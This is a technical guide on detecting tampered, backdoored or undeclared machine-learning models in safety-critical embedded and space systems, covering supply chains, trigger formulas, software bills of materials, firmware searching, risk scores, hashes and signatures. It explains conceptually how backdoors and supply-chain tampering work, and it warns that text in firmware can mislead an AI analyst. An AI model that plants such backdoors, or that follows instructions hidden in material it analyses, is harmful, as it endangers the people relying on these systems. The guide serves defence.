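# Keeping tampered and hidden machine-learning models out of safety-critical embedded systems

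## How machine-learning models get into embedded and space systems

An embedded system is a computer inside a larger machine that does a fixed job, such as working a car's brakes, dosing insulin, opening a refinery valve or turning a satellite towards the Sun. More and more of these computers run machine-learning models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using many examples. Engineers don't write its rules and can rarely work them out by reading the weights. Builders seldom make every part themselves. They buy hardware, download software and rent cloud services, and any of these can bring in a model that the supplier did not declare or that somebody has altered.

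An embedded system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or wreck the machine. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) describes how industry came to handle such systems. The international standard IEC 61508 had plant builders grade their safety functions by risk, and a later one, IEC 61511, called for separate safety equipment with its own sensors and logic. If the pressure in a vessel leaves the safe range, that equipment moves the valves, whatever the main controller is doing. It works only while its sensors give correct readings, so a neural network inside a sensor becomes part of the safety case.

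Buyers usually choose commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components to save money. These components come ready-made, usually without source code or design files. In the survey *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, whose data now run to 2026, Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues (2023) list cheap parts among the causes of the growth in active satellites, from about 4,867 in 2019 to over 12,000 in 2025. They also point out that attackers can buy and study the same parts, and that patches may come late or, after launch, not at all.

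For neural networks, speed is a second reason. The main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover has a radiation-hardened processor that runs at 200 MHz with 256 MB of memory, while the helicopter that travelled with it used a commercial smartphone chip. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6U CubeSat, a satellite of roughly 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres, that carried an NVIDIA Jetson, a small commercial graphics computer. The Jetson ran Ubuntu Linux, the robotics framework ROS 2, Docker containers, the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, and an open-source file system. Few teams could write all of this software from scratch, and each item has its own maintainers and dependencies.

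The builder of a servicing satellite might buy a camera module for docking. The module photographs the other spacecraft, a neural network inside the module estimates the distance, and the satellite's controller brakes based on that estimate. The supplier delivers the module as a sealed unit with a data sheet.

In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) used publicly available parts to build the core of a system that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from images. They adapted DINOv3, an image model from Meta, to mark 11 known points on pictures of the satellite. A geometric solver then calculates the position and orientation from those points. On laboratory images of a mock-up under a harsh lamp, their best configuration had an average orientation error of 1.56°. The system has not flown. Some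 errors were far larger, even without an attacker. In three configurations of a smaller version, a single impossible solution put the satellite 500 metres or more from its true position. Anyone checking a docking camera for tampering has to distinguish tampering from failures like these.

### The route from data to device

*Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) documents almost the whole route into a space system for a model with a less delicate job, spotting aircraft from orbit. The model is built for Google's Coral Edge TPU, an accelerator (a chip that runs neural networks quickly at low power, here about 2 watts). The team tested it on the ground, so the 25–30 frames per second they give for orbit is a projection.

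| Step | In the aircraft detector | Who could alter the model here |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30,874 labelled aircraft from HRPlanesV2, a public dataset on the Roboflow platform | Contributors and labellers; the platform |
| Download | Ready-trained weights for a small detector, YOLO11n | The weights' maker; the download site; anyone who can swap the file in transit |
| Fine-tuning (further training for the task) | 20 passes over the aircraft images, on a cloud service or a workstation | Staff; the cloud provider; authors of the training software |
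| Quantization | Conversion of the weights to 8-bit integers | Whoever wrote or runs the converter |
| Compilation | Translation into the chip's own instructions | The compiler's maker; whoever controls the build computer |
| Installation | Loading before launch, or later by radio | The integrator; ground-station operators |
| Running | Execution on the accelerator | The chip's maker; other software on board |

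This chip accepts only 8-bit integers, so the model has to be quantized, which shrinks its weights by about 75%. The chip has only 8 MB of memory next to its processor. A model that doesn't fit must also use the satellite's main computer, and runs much more slowly. This limit was the main reason for choosing YOLO11n, which takes 5.22 MB, over a model of nearly equal accuracy that takes 188.85 MB.

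More sources can influence a model than the table shows. Helicopters were scarce in the public dataset, so Delgado-Rosa and colleagues made about 2,226 more pictures of them with FLUX.1, a downloaded image generator, and labelled them with an earlier version of their detector. This raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 77.9% to 82.2%. An assessor who asks only where the final file came from will miss the generator and the earlier detector, which both shaped the model but would not fly with it.

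Fine-tuning can also leave most of a downloaded model unchanged. Church and Nikolian froze the original DINOv3 weights and trained a small set of added weights, about 0.5–3% as many as the original. If a supplier builds a docking camera's model this way, someone else has trained nearly all of its weights, and the supplier may know little more about them than the buyer does.

Conversion changes the model file, so the file used in flight is not the one the engineers validated. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, therefore compress the model on the ground into one fixed file. They identify it by hashes, short fingerprints that change if the file changes, and have its outputs compared with the original model's before anyone loads it or sends it to space. Some attacks exploit the conversion so that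 the harmful behaviour appears only in the converted model.

A model can also change after launch. In August 2025, Lupu and colleagues trained their network aboard the satellite, using labels they had sent from Earth. Anyone who controls the labels or the radio link in such a mission can influence the weights after all pre-launch checks are over.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only in the presence of a trigger, an input pattern or condition that the attacker chose. For an image classifier the definition is short. Let f be the model, x a clean image and y its correct label. The attacker picks a pattern δ, a mask m and a target label t, and forms the triggered image

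x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The model has a backdoor if, for nearly all images, f(x) = y and f(x′) = t.

The mask gives each pixel a value m between 0 and 1. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. Values in between blend the two. For example, when m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Other triggers, such as a rotation of the whole image, need a different formula, but the two conditions on f stay the same.

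*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) uses the same construction, with the mask inverted, to describe Neural Cleanse, a program that searches models for backdoors. The paper also notes that untampered models have weaknesses that a suitable "adversarial patch" can exploit to cause a wrong answer. The formula alone doesn't distinguish such a patch from a trigger. Defenders who search for triggers rely on size, because patches that fool a clean model tend to be large relative to the image, while planted triggers tend to be small. This method is not fully reliable, since an attacker can choose a larger trigger.

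Two numbers describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images for which f(x) = y. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images for which f(x′) = t, excluding images whose correct label is already t. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly and gives the attacker's label on 882 of 900 triggered ones, its clean accuracy is 95% and its attack success rate is 98%. An acceptance test on clean images would show only the 95%. Defenders also need both figures, because erasing a backdoor is little use if it ruins the model's clean accuracy. *DHBE* (2023), a study of ways to erase backdoors, plots one against the other.

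A docking camera outputs a distance rather than a label, so the definition needs a tolerance. On clean images the estimate must lie within, say, 2% of the true distance, and an attack succeeds if the trigger shifts the estimate by more than some amount that would affect control. Small shifts can matter because of how the solver calculates distance. Two points on the target a length L apart, at distance D, appear F·L/D apart in the image, where F is the camera's focal length, and the solver inverts this formula to get D. If a trigger makes the network place the points 10% too close together, the solver's answer is D/0.9. At a true distance of 20 metres, the module would then report 22.2 metres, and the controller would brake as though it had 2.2 metres more room than it does.

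### Three cases to keep apart

"Tampered" covers situations that call for different checks. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an early list of such failures, has separate entries for three deliberate attacks: an attacker compromises a model during download, a provider delivers a model with a backdoor, and an attacker uses ordinary software exploits against the programs around a model.

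The download attack and the dishonest provider both produce a declared model that has been altered. The docking camera's data sheet names the network, so the buyer can ask for the file, its history and a chance to test it. Comparing hashes will expose a file that someone swapped in transit, but not a backdoor that the maker planted before publishing the hash.

None of the eleven deliberate attacks on the 2019 list covers a model that the supplier doesn't declare. In this case, the data sheet lists only "image processing". The supplier may have no malicious intent. It may have replaced an old edge-finding routine with a small neural network in a firmware release and considered the change an internal detail. But the buyer then plans tests for the old kind of program, and any backdoor would be in a component that nobody thought to examine.

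Ordinary malicious code may also arrive with a model or feed it false data. Stored models sometimes include scripts or templates that run on loading. A corrupted driver could alter the picture before it reaches the network or overwrite the network's distance estimate afterwards, and flight software offers similar opportunities for attack. In all these cases the weights may be sound, so testing them won't reveal the fault, and conventional software security has to find it.

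### Little power, little memory and almost no repair

Embedded platforms allow very little of what an administrator can do about a distrusted model on an office server, such as logging everything it does, running a second model beside it and replacing it the same day. Ellis and colleagues list the constraints that industrial equipment and spacecraft share: scarce computing power and memory, service lives of a decade or more, and limited physical access (usually none for spacecraft). A device with hard timing deadlines cannot run security software that takes an unpredictable share of processor time, and many older devices have no room for such software.

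Satellites have the tightest power limits. A CubeSat of the size that Delgado-Rosa and colleagues plan for typically generates 10–30 watts in total. Church and Nikolian's Jetson board drew 32.0 watts running their largest network at full speed, which took 133.8 milliseconds per pass. When limited to 10.8 watts, it took 419.8 milliseconds. Running this network leaves no power for a second one to check it. Its power use is not unusual. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of models on reconfigurable chips, found that 43% drew more than 5 watts.

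An onboard computer can also lose power in the middle of a computation. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) presents software that saves a model's progress so that it can resume after the satellite's platform shuts down the payload computer. The same shutdowns could interrupt a long integrity check on that computer.

In the aircraft-spotting design, the satellite has only 10–15 minutes of contact per pass over a ground station, and its low-speed radio link carries 9.6 kilobits per second. At that rate, the 5.22 MB detector would take about 73 minutes to send, or five to eight passes with nothing else on the link. Logs also have to travel over slow links, and Peled and colleagues warn that limited bandwidth and compressed telemetry make corrupted data hard to notice.

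In practice, operators repair a spacecraft by sending a software update by radio, and a failed update can disable the craft permanently. Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models*, treat uploading new weights after launch as operationally impractical for many inspection craft, and investigate changing the model's written instructions instead. This saves bandwidth, but a line of text can then change what the spacecraft looks for, so operators would have to guard that text as they guard commands.

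Radiation flips bits in memory, and Peled and colleagues note that quantized models may be more sensitive to this. A strange output from a model in orbit may come from an attack, a particle strike or poor lighting, and nobody can retrieve the hardware to find out which.

### Models now in orbit

Spacecraft carried artificial intelligence long before neural networks were practical on board. NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, tested a control program based on symbolic reasoning, and the French DEMETER satellite of 2004 used a small neural network on scientific signals. The best-known modern example is Φ-sat-1, a European CubeSat launched on 3 September 2020. Its cloud-detection network, CloudScout, discards cloudy pictures before the satellite transmits them, so a mistake means losing a photograph. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) reports that CloudScout is 92% accurate,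 takes 325 milliseconds per inference, uses 1.8 watts and is 2.1 MB in size.

More recent models help determine where the spacecraft points. CogniSAT-6, launched in March 2024, detects ships and uses the result to direct its observations. Lupu and colleagues connected their network to the satellite's attitude control, so that the satellite turned to follow the Moon as the network detected it in thermal images. This is much closer to the docking camera, because a wrong output moves the spacecraft.

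Language models came next. Deng and colleagues report that an assistant combining ground and onboard models reached China's space station in July 2025. They also describe ASTREA, in which a 1.54-billion-parameter model, reduced to 4 bits per weight, ran on a payload outside the International Space Station and took from about 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes to respond. In April 2026 the satellite YAM-9 used Google's Gemma 3, with software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to find areas of interest from plain-language requests. Human Progress' *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* and a notice from the satellite's operator, Loft Orbital, *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit* (2026), both call this the first reported vision-language model in orbit.

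Data-centre hardware has also reached space. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, that carries four of Google's TPU chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, Beals had announced the first AI response from a TPU in space (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The response was a haiku written by Gemma 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*).

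*Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a consortium's plan to fly 50 connected satellites carrying a store of open-source models, from which customers would choose what to run on the satellites' data. This matters to an assessor because the choice of model, which today mostly happens on the ground with time for tests, would happen in orbit at a customer's request.

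### The public record of incidents

Peled and colleagues collected more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026, including jamming, false navigation signals and break-ins at ground stations. They know of no publicly confirmed case caused at root by an attack on machine learning, and they class such attacks as prospective threats.

That finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Few satellites carried neural networks for most of those decades, and those that did mostly used them to sort images. Public reports rarely specify which subsystem failed, and the survey leaves out technical failures that didn't look suspicious, so it would miss a backdoor mistaken for a sensor glitch. It also covers only satellites and related services, so it provides no evidence about cars, medical devices or factories.

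Attackers have also had easier ways into space systems. In the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, one of the survey's two case studies, they exploited outdated ground-based remote-access infrastructure.

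## Finding the models inside supplied parts

An assessor can test or confine only the models they know about, so the first step is to list every model in the system. The easiest source for this list is the supplier of each part.

### What to ask suppliers

The wording of the question matters. A supplier that has replaced an old edge-finding routine with a small neural network may quite honestly answer "no" when a buyer asks whether its camera contains AI. It is safer to ask whether any part of the product, or any online service it contacts, calculates an output from numbers that a training procedure set. For each model that turns up, the buyer needs to know:

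- which file holds the model, and the hash of the version that runs on the device
- who trained it, from which earlier model and on what data
- which of the product's outputs depend on it
- whether it can change after delivery, through updates or by learning on the device
- which accelerators, radios and network connections the product contains, including any that the supplier has switched off

The contract should require notice before a firmware release adds or replaces a model. It should also give the buyer an unencrypted copy of the firmware and permission to examine it, since many licences forbid examination. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, pairs each attack with countermeasures. One countermeasure in its entry *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022) is to review a supplier before signing anything, which is also when a buyer has the most leverage.

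How much a buyer learns about the models in a supplied part depends heavily on its leverage over the supplier. Tzoumas (2026) interviewed Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, for *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a white paper on the website of the edge-AI company Latent AI. Shanahan recalled that vendors on Project Maven, an early military AI programme, had to let the government see their source code as a condition of the work. With today's large models, he said, the government "isn't getting a lot of visibility" into the data, the training or the weights. A firm buying six camera modules has less leverage than the government, so it can expect less visibility.

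### Bills of materials for software and for models

A bill of materials puts the supplier's answers into a form that programs can read. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the current baseline for ordinary software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It has 17 data fields, eight about each component and nine about the list itself. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a longer set of fields for AI, to be used in addition to the ordinary set. These fields fall into seven groups, and those for models and datasets matter most here.

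| What the fields describe | Fields |
|---|---|
| Each software component (CISA) | Name, producer, version, identifiers, hash value, hash algorithm, licence, dependency relationship |
| The list itself (CISA) | Author, author's signature, version, timestamp, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |
| Each model (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
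| Each dataset (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |

"Generation context" means when the author made the list, which can be before the build from source code, during the build, or after it from the finished program. For a sealed module, the buyer should ask for a list made after the build, because conversion and compilation can add parts that don't appear in the source code.

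The dataset fields would have revealed the hidden models that contributed to the aircraft detector Delgado-Rosa and colleagues built. The provenance field describes how the supplier made any synthetic data, so it would have included the image generator that drew the extra helicopters. Labelling tools are listed in the dependency relationship field, which would have included the earlier detector used to label data for that project.

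The G7 document makes none of this compulsory. In its notice on the document, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the text to change as the technology does. The working group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, which would have helped in judging the damage a compromise could do. It left the field out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules.

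CycloneDX and SPDX are the two dominant file formats for listing a product's components. CycloneDX version 1.7, defined in the 2025 edition of Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, covers hardware, services and machine-learning models as well as software. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, gained separate profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0. An SPDX file can link a model to its training and test data, and it has a field for autonomy.

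A CycloneDX entry for the docking camera could look like this. The supplier and details are invented, and the structure follows the example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Optics",
      "name": "docking-range-net",
      "version": "3.2",
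      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 hexadecimal digits)" }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "publisher": "Meta", "name": "DINOv3" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "marking points on a spacecraft",
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
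          "datasets": [ { "ref": "docking-images" } ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Untested with the Sun in the field of view"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "docking-images",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Docking training images"
    }
  ]
}
```

An assessor would send this entry back with questions. It gives no version or hash for the ancestor, so a reader can't tell which DINOv3 file the supplier started from. It doesn't state where the training images came from. It also doesn't specify whether the model's own hash is for the file before quantization or the one on the device, and only the second is useful for checking a delivery. A supplier could even leave out the whole "modelCard" block. The documentation of SBoM, a software library for writing these files, lists the block as something that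 "SHOULD" accompany a model, which in standards language is a recommendation.

### What such a list cannot show

An ordinary software bill of materials can omit models. CISA asks for every component at every depth, but lets suppliers exclude "non-code files". A file of weights contains no code in the usual sense, so a supplier could leave it out and still claim to meet the baseline. The program that runs the weights is code, so it should be listed. If a camera's list includes TensorFlow Lite, which runs models, but no model, the buyer should ask what the camera uses it for.

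The guidance also calls for authors to mark whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The distinction is useful because "withheld" means that somebody has the answer and a contract might extract it, while "unknown" means that the supplier never had control over that part. But an author who doesn't know that a component exists can't mark it as either. If the camera maker bought its image sensor with a small network already inside, the network may be missing from a list that everyone involved believes to be complete. A signature on the list shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct.

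Even a complete and honest entry doesn't show what is inside a model. Tzoumas points out that nobody can recover the training data from finished weights, and names two vision models suited to small devices, Microsoft's Florence-2-large and Google's OWLv2, whose publishers never fully disclosed their training data. A supplier that builds on either model can't complete the dataset fields, even if it wants to.

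### Undisclosed functions in purchased devices

Public cases of hidden machine-learning models in safety-critical products are hard to find, but some products have contained other functions that their buyers didn't know about. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency reported that the firmware of the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside patient monitor, contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university. The monitor sent patient data to that address and could download files from it to overwrite its own. The danger to hospitals was much the same whether this was deliberate or careless, but the security company Claroty later argued that careless design was more likely, because the manual told hospitals to give that same address to their own monitoring server.

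In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. The report relied on two unnamed people and identified no manufacturer, so it is much weaker evidence than the firmware analysis of the monitor.

Both cases show that a device with undocumented functions can pass through ordinary purchasing, although neither involved a machine-learning model. Reading firmware exposed the monitor's address, but finding an extra radio required opening the device that contained it.

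### Searching firmware for models

The buyer first needs the firmware image, which can come from the supplier, an update file or the device's memory chip. An unpacking program such as binwalk separates the image into its file systems, programs and leftover data. The assessor then looks for several signs of a model, because checking for only one would miss some models.

| Sign | Where to look | What it misses |
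|---|---|---|
| Known file formats | Unpacked files and update packages | Formats without a fixed marker; encrypted files; weights that a model compiler merged into a program |
| Inference libraries (software that runs models) | Names of libraries and functions, error messages, the ordinary bill of materials | Programs stripped of names; compiled networks that need no library |
| Large blocks of weights | Byte statistics for each region of the image | Small networks; compressed or encrypted regions |
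| Unexplained accelerator use | Chips on the board, drivers, load during operation | Networks on the main processor |
| Memory, power and timing | Bench measurements in every operating mode | Small networks; networks that seldom run |
| Network traffic | Connections during use and updates | Models that run entirely on the device; the content of encrypted messages |

The quickest check is to search for the identifying bytes of known file formats. A TensorFlow Lite file has the letters "TFL3" in its fifth to eighth bytes, and a file in GGUF, a common format for language models, begins with "GGUF". Models compiled for Google's Coral chip stay in the TensorFlow Lite format, so this search would find the aircraft detector at once. It would miss files in ONNX, another common format, because they have no fixed opening bytes. To find those, the assessor has to try reading each candidate file as ONNX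 and check whether the result is a sensible network.

Weights also form a recognisable pattern of bytes. In the usual 32-bit format, every number with an absolute value between 1/128 and 2 has one of only eight possible leading bytes, four for positive numbers and four for negative. Trained weights mostly fall in or near this range, so a region of several megabytes in which every fourth byte mostly takes the same few values is probably a model. Quantization to 8 bits removes this pattern. The values then cluster around the middle of the scale, and recorded sound can look similar.

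Searching by size can find a large model but not a small one. The 5.22 MB aircraft detector would be conspicuous in a camera's firmware. But a network with 10 inputs, 16 units in a middle layer and one output has only 193 weights, which take 772 bytes in 32-bit form, and every control program contains calibration tables of that size. To find such a network, somebody has to follow the code that uses the table and notice that it multiplies, adds and applies a nonlinear function, as a neural network does.

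Models are also hard to find in reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), where the network can become part of the chip's circuit configuration and leave no model file. Ellis and colleagues want this low-level configuration included in the bill of materials too, because it is hard to read and test.

Bench tests can reveal models that file searches miss. SPARTA recommends running supplied software on a FlatSat, a satellite's electronics laid out on a table, or on a simulated copy. The assessor shows the camera blank frames, then stars, then a mock-up of the target, and records power use and processing time. A module that supposedly runs a fixed edge-finding routine should take a predictable time for a given image size. If an accelerator becomes active whenever a spacecraft comes into view, the supplier should explain why. An innocent explanation is quite possible, since chips that run neural networks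 often process video as well.

Comparing each firmware release with the previous one takes little effort and suits the most likely case, in which a supplier adds a neural network and doesn't think it worth mentioning. A new library, or several megabytes of new data in a release described as "minor improvements", is easy to spot in a comparison even if it would have gone unnoticed in a first inspection.

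### Can a small team now afford to read the binaries?

In 2023 Ellis and colleagues called full manual testing of a spacecraft's hardware or software "nearly impossible" and looked to automated testing instead. The obstacle was labour, because vendors deliver compiled programs and a skilled analyst can spend weeks working out what one of them does. Language models can now do much of this work. They can run the unpacking tools, translate machine code into approximate source code, suggest names for functions and trace how data moves from a camera to the program's output.

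The costs have fallen to a level a small firm can afford. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average of about $152 per task. They worked from source code, though, which buyers of sealed modules rarely have.

BinaryAudit, a test that the software company Quesma published in February 2026, is closer to the buyer's position. Quesma hid backdoors in compiled network programs, including some common in embedded devices, and gave AI models free reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half of the backdoors, and many models also reported backdoors in clean programs. Much stronger models have come out since, so the detection rate should be higher today. A team can measure detection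 on a particular vendor's firmware by planting a small, harmless neural network in a test image and checking whether an AI model finds it.

Looking for a neural network should also be easier than looking for a backdoor in ordinary code. A backdoor can be a single changed comparison among a million instructions, but running a network requires loops that multiply and add long rows of stored numbers, and these loops look similar across programs. A small team can now do a first pass over every supplied binary, and there is little excuse for skipping it on a part that can cause a collision.

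Most of the effort now goes into checking the model's answers. Someone has to confirm each reported neural network in the code or by bench testing, and a report of "nothing found" applies only to the firmware the model actually examined. The assessor should ask the model to account for every region of the image and treat any region it can't explain as unsearched. Neither a person nor a model can read encrypted firmware. Sending a vendor's firmware to an online AI service may break the licence, which is a reason to run a downloadable model locally. Text inside the firmware can also mislead the model, so the analysis should run on an isolated machine.

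When this work succeeds, the assessor knows that the part contains a network, where the network's input comes from and what uses its output. The assessor can't tell from the surrounding code whether the network's weights contain a backdoor.

### Ranking the models by the harm they could do

A satellite or a car may contain dozens of models, too many to examine closely, so assessors use criticality analysis to decide where to focus. SPARTA describes this as identifying the functions essential to a mission, along with their components and data flows, and concentrating supply-chain protection there. For models, the assessor traces each output forward until it moves something, informs someone or is discarded. The assessor then asks what would happen if that output were wrong at the worst possible moment, and whether an independent safeguard would intervene.

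For a servicing satellite, part of the result might look like this:

| Model | What uses its output | Worst plausible result | What could prevent it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network in the docking camera | The controller, for braking | Collision | A separate range sensor, if there is one | First |
| Fault detector for telemetry | Operators, who read its alarms | A real fault goes unnoticed | Fixed limits on temperature and voltage | Second |
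| Cloud filter | The transmitter's queue | Lost photographs | Operators who notice missing pictures | Third |

The ranking covers only wrong answers. If the program that loads the cloud filter shares a computer with the thruster controls, malicious code in that program could do far more damage than losing a photograph. Until somebody finds out what a sealed part contains, its priority should be based on the worst damage its connections allow.

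SPARTA also has a stricter rule that prohibits machine-executable code that comes without source code from suppliers who offer little or no warranty. Taken literally, this would rule out many off-the-shelf modules. It works better when applied only to the top of the ranking, where a project can justify paying for source code or for a different supplier.

### The risk scores of Shigol and colleagues

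Criticality analysis ranks by consequences but does not estimate how likely an attack is. In February 2026, Shigol, Peled and colleagues tried to quantify both in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*. They adapted a method from *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) that was designed for any system that uses machine learning.

The method has a user describe the system in a questionnaire, which ChatGPT rewords to suit the case. The answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, give the feasibility of each attack and the severity of its effects. Success rates come from a database of published attacks. For a digital attack (d) and a physical one (p), with feasibility F and success rate R, the likelihood is

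L = 1 − (1 − F_d·R_d)(1 − F_p·R_p)

and the risk score is S = 10·L·I, where I combines the severities s₁, s₂ and so on. Shapira and colleagues describe I as growing with each severity, which fits I = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…. The formula they print lacks the leading "1 −", so that a worse effect would lower the risk. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper has to correct this.

This example uses invented values for a backdoor in the docking camera. If F_d = 0.6 and R_d = 0.9, the digital part is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If F_p = 0.3 and R_p = 0.5, the physical part is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Then L = 1 − 0.46 × 0.85 = 0.609. With severities of 0.8 and 0.5, I = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The score is 10 × 0.609 × 0.9, or about 5.5 out of 10.

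For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added papers on space systems to the database. They also added three sets of weights for how easily an attacker can get in, based on location, orbit and operator. User equipment has a weight of 1.0, ground systems 0.7, payloads 0.4 and the satellite's own core systems 0.1. Low orbit has a weight of 1.0, medium 0.8 and geostationary 0.7. Private and research operators have a weight of 0.8, commercial ones 0.5 and governments 0.2. The researchers then scored five uses of machine learning from published studies, averaging over the five highest-scoring attacks on each. A dash means no attack of that kind was among the five highest-scoring.

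| Use | Wrong outputs (integrity) | Slowed or blocked service (availability) | Leaked data or model (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamforming, geostationary orbit | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| Frequency allocation | 8.93 | – | – |
| Detecting anomalies in traffic, on the ground | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| Detecting faults from telemetry | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |
| Avoiding jamming, low orbit | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |

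Beamforming, the steering of a communication satellite's radio beams, was rated the most exposed of the five uses. The scores are a better guide than the paper's abstract, which calls anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection "especially vulnerable" even though those two have the lowest integrity scores. The most frequent attack was a kind of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training or retraining. It appeared in four of the five uses, with an average score of 8.42.

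There are several reasons to be cautious about these success rates. They come from papers that GPT-4o read and summarised, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the resulting records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Over 80% of the records concern integrity attacks and only 4% concern availability, so the estimates for availability attacks rest on far fewer cases. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that worked, so the rates may be too high. Where the database has no close match for a system, the method averages over looser matches, so a success rate for a satellite may come largely from experiments on quite different systems.

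Before using feasibility, the method takes its logarithm and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on a system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. Three attacks with raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, for example, become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the system were much harder to reach and all three raw values fell to a tenth of their size, the rescaled values would not change. A weight for orbit or ownership that applied equally to every attack would therefore have almost no effect. Shigol and colleagues did see scores shift when they changed the weights, so the weights must enter in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. Until that is clear, it is risky to compare scores between satellite systems.

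Their check on the weights is also weaker than it sounds. They varied the gap between orbits and found that poisoning still came first, but a satellite's orbit is the same whichever attack it faces, so changing that factor can't reorder the attacks. The text also describes frequency allocation as running on board, where the weight is 0.4, while the chart of results labels it ground-based, where the weight is 0.7.

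Shigol and colleagues call the weights heuristic and want experts to calibrate them. They did not test attacks on a real system, and none of their five use cases involves a camera or docking. An assessor can still use their questions about access, feedback to the attacker and retraining to decide which attacks on a given model deserve attention. For the docking camera, the distance network already ranks first by consequences, and no plausible correction to a score based on the literature would move it below the cloud filter.

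## Checking where a model and its software came from

Suppose the supplier of the docking camera has declared its distance network and sent the model file. Before testing the file, the assessor should check whether it is the one the supplier made and whether it was made from the parts the supplier listed. Hashes, digital signatures and signed build records provide the evidence.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and cryptographers know no practical way to make another file with the same hash. The supplier hashes the file and sends the result to the buyer, who hashes the delivered file and compares the two values. If they match, the buyer has the same bytes that the supplier hashed.

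This check cannot detect changes made to the file before it was hashed. *Security Challenges of Complex Space Applications* (Paulik, 2024) describes an attacker with access to a developer's computer who alters a downloaded library after the package manager has installed it. The project's settings exclude downloaded libraries from code review, so the colleague who approves the developer's work never sees the change. The developer then builds the program, hashes it and sends the program and its hash to the customer. The customer calculates the same hash, even though the program is infected.

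The hash should also reach the buyer by a different route from the file, because an intruder who controls a download page with both on it can replace them together.

### Signatures

A signature ties a hash to a key. The signer uses a private key to calculate a value that anyone can check with the matching public key but nobody can produce without the private key.

A model is often a folder of files: weights, settings and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into units. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification therefore has the signer sign a list of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains its layers. The signing program works as follows:

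1. It hashes every file in the folder and lists the names and hashes.
2. It writes the list as a statement in the in-toto format, a general format for claims about files.
3. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature into one envelope.
4. It adds the certificate or key information needed for checking, and saves everything as a separate file, a "Sigstore bundle", beside the model.

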